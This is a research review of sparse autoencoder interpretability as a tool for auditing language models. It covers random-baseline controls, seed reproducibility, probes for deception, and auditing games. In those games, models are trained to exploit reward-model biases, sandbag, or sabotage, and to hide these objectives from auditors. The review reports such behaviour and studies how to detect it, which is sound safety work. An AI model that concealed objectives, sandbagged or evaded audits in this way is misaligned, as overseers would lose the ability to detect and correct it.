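Auditors also use features to change a model's behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the most readable dictionaries work best for this. They trained 90 dictionaries, covering five kinds at six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820, for each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. Every dictionary had about 16,000 features.

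For each dictionary, the researchers took the SAEBench interpretability score and then steered the model with 100 features while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

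Across pairs of dictionaries, Kendall's coefficient between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. It would be 1 if the more interpretable dictionary always steered better and −1 if it always steered worse. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs. This is better than chance, but not good enough for choosing a dictionary on its interpretability score alone.

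The association was strongest, at 0.54, for dictionaries with an L0 of about 50, which is within the range Google recommends. It was about 0.18 at an L0 of 160 or 320 and slightly negative above that. Each level had only 15 dictionaries, however, and only the 0.54 figure is clearly different from zero. For the three subject models, in order of size, the association was 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31. These figures show no trend with size, and the middle model comes from a different family.

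Average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues raised them to between 0.29 and 0.40 by selecting features that strongly changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. This selection doesn't use the features' labels, so an auditor who wants to steer a model would benefit from testing a feature's effect on the output before relying on its description.

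The paper also claims that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features, but the coefficient it relies on, −0.07, doesn't directly test this. It relates interpretability to each dictionary's percentage improvement after selection, not to how well the selected features steer. A dictionary that steered well before selection has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the coefficient could be near zero even if the more interpretable dictionaries still steered better after selection.

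## Whether the features beat random and simple baselines

Features can score well on interpretability even when the subject model has learned nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a copy of their one-layer model with scrambled weights as a control. Researchers have since run similar controls on larger models and randomised parts of the dictionary. Others have retrained dictionaries to see whether the same features reappear, or compared features with probes and other simple tools. The largest subject models in the control and retraining experiments had about 8 billion parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires extrapolation.

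### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the ordinary trained model with four altered versions:

- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
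- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, as a negative control

A language model described 100 features from each dictionary. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

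For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This trend is worrying for audits, because a score that separates learned from unlearned structure in a tiny model may not do so in a large one. However, the dictionaries grew along with the models, so model size may not be the cause. Heap and colleagues suspect that features in larger dictionaries are more specific, which makes the judge's task easier.

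A random network can produce readable features because its input is already sparse. Any one word is absent from most of a text. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few word directions, x = Dz, where z records which words are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

z is the same even though the directions have changed, so a dictionary can still find one direction per word. Real layers are more complicated, but in toy experiments a random two-layer network preserved or even increased the sparsity of its input. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result this explains.

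One feature from a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic description was about people or entities with authority over something. An auditor who read only the description would have thought the feature represented an abstract concept rather than just a string of letters.

To measure how tied a feature is to particular tokens, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activations:

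H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but was generally lower in the randomised versions and did not rise in this way. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model combined high entropy with a high interpretability score, which suggests that they represent concepts that can appear in many different words.

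The experiment therefore shows that a high average score does not prove that features reflect learned computation. It does not show that the features of trained models are artefacts, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also point to an earlier study of chess models, in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Chess may be a fairer test, because a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare or correspond to a single token. The same is true of deception, so an auditor should check whether a deception feature responds to deceit in varied wording or only to words like "lie".

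### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained subject model and randomised parts of the dictionary. Before that, they tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions. The dictionaries had the correct size and L0.

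When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other kinds of dictionary recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200 directions. It fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each token. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions they found were the most common ones.

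The artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not transfer. But they show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the rare concepts, which an auditor may need to find.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the largest subject model in the study. They trained each dictionary normally and in three restricted forms. One had random decoder directions that training could not change. Another had random encoder weights, so chance determined which direction in the activations each feature responded to. In the "soft-frozen" form, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

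The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

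The accuracy column shows how well one feature, chosen with labelled examples, could classify a known concept such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test is SAEBench's disentangling task, which tries to change one fact in the model's answers without changing related ones. For example, an edit might change the country given for Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

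According to the paper's abstract, random baselines match fully trained dictionaries, but its classification figure comes from the random-direction baseline and its editing figure from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained dictionaries on every measure. Across both subject models, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. The more important finding is that the gaps are often small. Anyone choosing the best of 73,728 features will find some that correlate with a concept by chance.

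The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose freely. Up to 36% of the squared length can therefore be learned, and the encoder is not restricted at all. The automated interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, so a well-trained encoder may be enough to explain why the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The interpretability score does detect learning in this case, although it says little about whether the decoder directions are right.

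Korznikov and colleagues also tried keeping each feature's direction at a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction, so that training could determine less than 10% of its squared length. Classification accuracy was then 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. Both are lower than the trained dictionary's scores, but nearly random directions come so close that a good score on these tests is a poor basis for trusting a feature.

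The editing test is almost uninformative on Llama 3 8B. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target but leaves everything else intact. One random dictionary had collapsed completely, explaining none of the variance and classifying at chance, yet it scored 0.485. The equivalent fully trained dictionary scored 0.527. The near-tie on the largest model is therefore due as much to a weak test as to weak features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

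### Whether the same features come back

If a dictionary lists the subject model's true features, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should list them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched the features one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

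For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, dictionaries with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Both the model and the dictionaries were larger for Llama, so the drop may not be due to model size. Within Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, as did dictionaries with more active features per token. Longer training increased the overlap.

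Stability across seeds also depends on the kind of dictionary. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with the ordinary ReLU and sparsity penalty, found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU dictionaries of this kind are more stable than TopK ones. But comparing dictionaries that start from the same weights can easily overstate stability. Google DeepMind's team told them that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope suite had the same random seed, so the suite can't be used to measure how much its features depend on the seed.

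Some features that appeared in only one dictionary were still interpretable. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had an interpretability score of 0.87, though its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had higher scores on average. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

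An auditor who finds no relevant feature could therefore have found one with a different seed. The experiment casts less doubt on a feature that an auditor *has* found, because its absence from a second dictionary doesn't make it wrong. The auditor still needs to test that feature directly, such as by steering with it or checking how it responds to near misses.

Some of the disagreement may also have a more benign explanation, because two dictionaries might describe the same plane with different axes. Suppose one uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Either pair can represent every point in the plane, but the best one-to-one matching gives a cosine of only 0.6 for both features, so neither would count as shared. A 2026 study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues supports this explanation. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh,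 Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the study found that unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds.

This would make groups of features more trustworthy than individual ones, but auditors read and search labels for individual features. A feature that carries little information on average can still be important, since a feature for a rare behaviour would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

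Ghosh and colleagues looked at how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data. They worked with Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and, as the largest subject model, Qwen3-8B. They compared dictionaries trained on 5 million, 25 million or 50 million activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature, for two kinds of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B:

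| Dictionary | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

Reconstructions from the smallest budget preserved the subject model's predictions almost as well as the reference reconstructions did. Single-feature classification scores were also close, and some other benchmark scores were higher with less data. An auditor could not have learned from any of these measurements that only 2% of the features matched. In one loosely matched pair of features from the ReLU dictionaries, the 5-million version responded to words about medicine, especially cancer, while the reference version responded to mathematical expressions and code.

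The true reproducibility may be lower than the table suggests, because the dictionaries may have started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues give the index numbers of three matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Still, it isn't realistic to expect 100% from dictionaries with different seeds, since Paulo and Belrose found only 30% to 42% with much more training data.

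When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were unusually far apart instead of picking them at random, interpretability scores improved in 79% of matched comparisons, but the reconstructions preserved the subject model's predictions less well. Higher scores can thus come from a less representative sample of what the model does.

### The search for a correct set of features

Seed dependence would matter less if training approximated an ideal dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be broken down further. The results from different seeds count against uniqueness, and the paper tests the other two properties.

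To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, the researchers added features to it from a larger one. If adding a feature reduced the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the feature duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, and the researchers used it to replace the features it resembled. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for the larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

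Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted features by similarity. On GPT-2, a feature from the larger dictionary counted as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. Adding new features usually reduced the error. The researchers could move step by step from the 768-feature dictionary to one with 12,288 features by adding new features and swapping similar ones, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average. The smaller dictionaries' errors therefore came partly from missing features, not only from coarse ones. For Gemma, the researchers set the threshold at 0.4 after exploring the data, so the number of new features there depends partly on their judgement.

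Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary contains no new information, but it is sparser, which the training loss rewards. The same incentive produces absorption.

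To test whether such combinations can be split into simpler parts, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The parts tended to resemble the features of smaller dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features. These results suggest that larger dictionaries can also move away from it by merging concepts that a smaller one separates. They don't show whether the subject model itself represents these concepts merged or separately. The direction for Einstein may resemble a sum of other directions only because he was a famous German-born scientist, while the model still represents him as one unit.

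Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for research, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't tell which size is suitable. The number of features about deception or power also depends on the dictionary, so it is not a property of the subject model. A developer's report that a new model has fewer of these features than the last one would be reassuring only if the dictionaries were trained in the same way and the result held across seeds.

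### Known concepts

A feature that detects harmful requests better than a probe does is useful to an auditor even if training the autoencoder with another seed wouldn't produce it. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same labelled examples and access to the same parts of the text.

The second condition turns out to matter a lot. A probe on the last token sees one activation, while a classifier that pools features over a whole passage sees all of them. A probe on ordinary activations can have the same advantage if it learns a weighted average:

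p = Σₜ wₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1 and favour the tokens that matter for the task. This is called attention pooling. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse probing, or classification from a few features. Pooled features at first appeared to have an advantage, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it shrank when Kantamneni's team added attention-pooled probes on ordinary activations to the comparison.

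Sparse autoencoders have also outperformed baselines in some comparisons. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) obtained positive results with feature-based classifiers on Gemma models, but compared them with a weaker baseline, probes on the last token's activation. The sparse probing study shows that a stronger baseline can remove part of an apparent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues nevertheless caution against attributing Gallifant and colleagues' results to the baseline, because both studies examined pooling and they also differed in data, feature selection and classifiers.

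In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope dictionaries, published negative results from tests of whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent, including in data unlike the training examples. One might expect features to do well on such data, because the autoencoder learns them without labels, whereas a probe can pick up quirks of its labelled examples. The team also announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe this as part of a wider turn towards "pragmatic" interpretability, prompted partly by findings that sparse autoencoders do worse than linear probes on practical tasks.

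Google kept working on the method after the decision and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. The decision is still significant evidence, because the team knew how to train dictionaries well and had good reason to want them to succeed.

The comparison looks similar for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench to compare methods for steering models and detecting concepts, and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A later benchmark, CLaS-Bench, tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. Its simple method is a difference in means, the same kind of direction that Templeton and colleagues compared with features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this method scored 84.5 when applied directly to activations and 42.3 when applied to feature strengths. The two versions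 steered at different layers, 20 and 25, which may explain part of the gap.

These results seem to contradict those from Claude 3 Sonnet, where features often steered better than simple directions. But that comparison used few examples and only included cases where a feature already worked. An auditor with plenty of examples should probably start with the simple direction, while one with only two or three might do better with a feature.

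Deception is the known concept auditors care about most, and probes have detected it well. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also report negative results for automatically labelled features on this task.

The probe's results are impressive but would not be enough to monitor a model that rarely deceives. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Training the probe also requires examples of deception, and nobody can be sure that they resemble a frontier model's deception. A feature would have the same problem with false alarms, and the auditor would still need examples to measure how often it misses deception.

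### Unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results come from using the method for the wrong task. A dictionary provides a list of candidate concepts before anyone has named or labelled them, and probes cannot replace that, however well they perform. A small example is the one-layer model's feature for base64 that encodes readable text.

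The argument is sound, but it defends sparse autoencoders only against comparisons with probes. Several of the control experiments are also relevant to discovery, and their results are mixed. In support of the argument, Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain information missing from smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose found readable features that appeared with one seed and not with another, so an auditor can discover more by training additional dictionaries.

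The same finding means that any single search is incomplete, and the auditor cannot see what it missed. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data also suggest that dictionaries mostly miss rare concepts. A concept nobody has thought of is not necessarily rare, but a frontier model's hidden objective might be, appearing in very few passages of ordinary text.

Searching a large dictionary also produces false discoveries. Suppose an auditor compares transcripts of suspicious behaviour with ordinary ones and looks for features that differ between them. If each irrelevant feature has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the test, a dictionary of 73,728 features will yield about 74 false discoveries by chance, many with plausible labels. The auditor can remove most of them by repeating the comparison on new transcripts, but this may be impossible if the behaviour has occurred only once.

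When investigators use sparse autoencoder features for discovery, the relevant baselines are other methods that can suggest a hypothesis without the labels that probes need, such as reading transcripts, questioning the model or searching its training data. A test of Peng and colleagues' claim in which investigators search without knowing the answer would therefore also need a comparison group that works without the features.

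## Four teams search for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published the kind of blind test that was missing for Claude 3 Sonnet. In this format, called an *auditing game*, a red team trains a flaw into a model, blue teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is, and the red team grades their answers. Four blue teams took part, and some used sparse autoencoders.

### Planting the objective

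Developers often fine-tune a chatbot to write responses that score highly on a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can get high scores by exploiting them.

The red team invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. In one of them, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-generated documents that presented the biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't tell how far the game extends the evidence from small models.

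The model was not trained to exploit the other five biases, so they served as a check on what it had learned. It exploited them too. The only link between the 52 behaviours was that the model believed reward models favour them, so this is good evidence of a general tendency to do whatever it thinks reward models rate highly, an objective the red team calls "RM-sycophancy".

Another check used biases that appeared only in the prompt. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model reads several news articles, one of which mentions something that reward models prefer, such as bullet points. The model then answers a question about a different article. The experimenters compare how often it adopts the preference when the preference is attributed to reward models and when it is attributed to someone else,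 such as a mathematician. This rules out a model that copies any preference it reads about. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

At first the model readily admitted to seeking high scores. So the red team trained it never to give this reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### The investigation

Three of the blue teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses through an API. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, told VentureBeat that such audits take a team a few days.

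After an open-ended period, each team learned one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the root cause and list the other things the model did for the same reason. The teams tried several approaches:

- They chatted with the model and catalogued its odd responses, of which there were many.
- They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- They wrote the opening of its answer as if it were a private note about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by saying that it should avoid mentioning reward models.
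- They examined sparse autoencoder features.

All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective and the biases. The team with API access did not. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. The teams could then read the full list of biases there or ask the model for everything it knew about reward model biases.

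The best-performing team found those documents with a sparse autoencoder, after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The route had four steps:

1. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. The autoencoder listed the features that were active on the prompt.
3. For each candidate feature, the researcher read the training passages on which it was most active.
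4. One feature was most active on passages about reward model biases, which led to the planted documents.

The dictionary in effect served as an index to the training data. The feature's meaning came from those passages, so a team with the weights but no data would have had much less evidence. Nobody tested that combination, because the team without data also had no weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to training data access. The way the teams reached their answers supports this, but the fact that three teams succeeded and the API team failed barely supports it. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams had to fail, the API team would fail one time in four by chance.

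### Whether ordinary search would have been enough

The feature search initially astonished Anthropic because it seemed to extract knowledge the model was hiding. But the prompt and the planted documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so a feature for that topic could be active on the prompt whether or not the model was pursuing the objective.

The earlier comparison with semantic search supports this explanation. Semantic search ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and the same sentence worked equally well there. Someone with the training data and a search engine could therefore have made the same breakthrough without looking inside the model.

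Features were more useful than text search when the starting point was the behaviour itself. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches for similar text, the search returns other recipes that give no evidence of a hidden objective. When the researchers looked at the features active while the model wrote such a recipe, they found features for reward model biases among those for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. Text search cannot show that the model uses what it learned from a suspicious document, even when it finds one.

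The example makes features look a little better than they should, however. An auditor who found the chocolate odd would probably search for "AI assistants adding chocolate to recipes" instead of pasting in the whole recipe. The planted documents describe exactly that behaviour, so that query might well have found them.

Prompting could also have helped the auditors. The red team had trained the model to hide its objective only when it played the assistant. When the researchers made it write the user's side of the conversation as well, it sometimes asked questions that gave the objective away. Sheshadri and colleagues report that 1.2% of samples from this method revealed information about reward model biases. A second method, which had the model continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour and its root cause, succeeded in 11.4% of samples. An auditor would therefore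 need about nine samples on average to get a revealing one, compared with 83 for the user role. An auditor who saw a single mention of reward models would not have solved the audit, but would know what to search for.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

Four teams are too few to measure how much any tool helps, and people can't play again once they know the answer. AI agents can, because each run starts without any memory of the others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, uses this to turn the game into a measurement:

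uplift of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

An agent that could chat with the model, analyse training data and use interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

The researchers found that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This suggests that features helped the agents even when text search was available, which the single matched query could not show. But the result may not carry over to people, because the agents sometimes lost track of their findings during a long investigation and a human auditor would not. The team also used this same game while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar problem.

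### Replications and related games on open models

Outsiders could not examine the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica, along with its training data, based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used the same planted documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

The replica reveals its objective less readily than the original. After training for concealment, it almost never disclosed the objective to an automated questioner, even one that was given the objective. The user-role and third-person methods also stopped working. But the evidence that the replica has a general objective is weaker. It did exploit held-out biases, but in the test with news articles, its preference for biases attributed to reward models increased only slightly.

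The researchers then examined it with Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama. Unlike the autoencoder in Anthropic's game, Goodfire's was not trained on the altered model's activations or on data that included the planted documents. For each feature, the researchers summed the activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in their preference data, and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals.

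One feature, number 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, such as by adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. These behaviours have little in common apart from the planted objective. The feature was also active on the planted documents. If these examples are typical, the model uses one internal direction for many of its odd behaviours, and a dictionary made for the original model can detect it. Auditors would then not have to train a new dictionary every time a developer fine-tunes a model.

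It is less clear that a blind auditor would have noticed. In the original Llama, feature 30277 is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. A label based on those passages would give no hint of reward model biases. The researchers could recognise the pattern in the replies because they knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game on the replica, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

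Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later made more progress on the replica's behaviours without using a sparse autoencoder. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of models with known behaviours. Adding the adapter to a model makes it describe its own behaviours. Across 100 questions, the replica's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. But none of the answers mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models, so they would have failed the original game, which required teams to find the root cause.

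Experiments with other planted objectives give a mixed picture of ordinary dictionaries. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, gave Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters three narrow objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. A standard sparse autoencoder trained on the altered Mistral model failed to rank a feature for the planted objective first. Their own method begins with a dictionary shared by four other models and fits it to the model under audit. It then trains a second sparse autoencoder on what remains:

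r = h − Dz

Here h is the audited model's activation, z holds the strengths of the shared features, and D contains their directions in the audited model. Features for ordinary topics mostly end up in Dz, so anything peculiar to the audited model should stand out in r. This method ranked the planted objective first in all six runs (three random seeds for each of the two models). It may be better than reading through a full dictionary when searching for an unknown problem, although the planted objectives were unusual enough to separate easily from what the other models had learned.

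The time and effort needed to train a sparse autoencoder can also keep auditors from trying one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some models deliberately underperformed on tests, the blue team did not use sparse autoencoders because it would have had to train one for each model. After the game, the researchers found suspicious features in two of the models, including features for programming errors and refusal. They were largely divided on whether these features would have helped the blue team.

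### From planted objectives to real ones

A real hidden objective probably won't come with documents that explain it. Anthropic concedes this and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between teams. The documents also made it easier for the sparse autoencoder to learn a feature for the concept. The coverage rule from Claude 3 Sonnet is that a concept is more likely to have its own feature if it is common in the training text, and this autoencoder's data included documents about the concept. A model that picked up a similar tendency from reinforcement learning alone might have no such feature, and an auditor would have no passages to read.

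Sheshadri and colleagues defend the objective as realistic because models do exploit errors in reward models, which contributes to sycophancy in frontier models. That is a fair reply to the charge that the objective is far-fetched, but it doesn't show that a naturally acquired version would be as easy to find.

The teams also had good reason to believe that the model had a hidden objective. An auditor of a new model has to decide whether a strange feature is a sign of trouble, and an exercise in which every model has a hidden objective cannot measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic with two benign ones. A human auditor used transcripts produced by an automated agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours. However, this audit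 used no features, and the sabotage models had not been trained to hide what they did.

False alarms matter less if the purpose of an audit is reassurance. Marks told VentureBeat that if people with a record of finding hidden goals examined a model and found none, this would provide some assurance. How much depends on how often they succeed when a goal is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, that auditors find a real one with probability s, and that they never accuse a sound model. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

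0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

At the single agent's success rate of 13%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to 8.8%. At the 42% rate, the chance falls to 6.1%, and at a 95% rate it would fall to about 0.6%. These success rates come from a planted objective, and nobody knows the rate for real ones.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of whether success in auditing games carries over to behaviours that nobody trained into the models. The researchers collected odd behaviours of this kind, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. To find the cause of each, an AI agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The researchers then gave another agent the transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit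 was to change the behaviour.

Some of these predicting agents could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. The researchers chose all three tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved the agents' predictions beyond what they achieved by reading the transcript alone. This held across two subject models and three families of predicting agent, even after efforts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools' descriptions usually covered the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were both already in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

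Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours they studied were mostly simpler than those in a safety assessment, and that more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations. They still find it discouraging that the tools failed where the causes were simple and easy to check. However, the agents could only read activations, and could not switch features on and off as Anthropic's researchers did with the omelette recipe. The negative result therefore applies to reading features, and does not show whether intervening on them would help with unplanted behaviours.

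## AuditBench compares auditing tools on 56 models

Anthropic's auditing game used one altered model, so some peculiarity of that model could have determined which tools looked useful. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on 56 altered models in *AuditBench*. They gave an AI agent one tool at a time and recorded how often it found the hidden behavior. One of the 12 tools, a sparse autoencoder, helped very little.

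### The models and the investigator

AuditBench trains Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript-trained* models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. *Document-trained* models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant showed the behaviour. The team then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a lighter or a stricter method. With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In a post on an earlier version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues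 report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against admission and about 2% after the stricter method.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a success rate of 35.5% would be

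√(0.355 × 0.645 / 896) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because there are only 14 behaviours and runs on the same one tend to succeed or fail together. A gap of two or three points between tools therefore means little.

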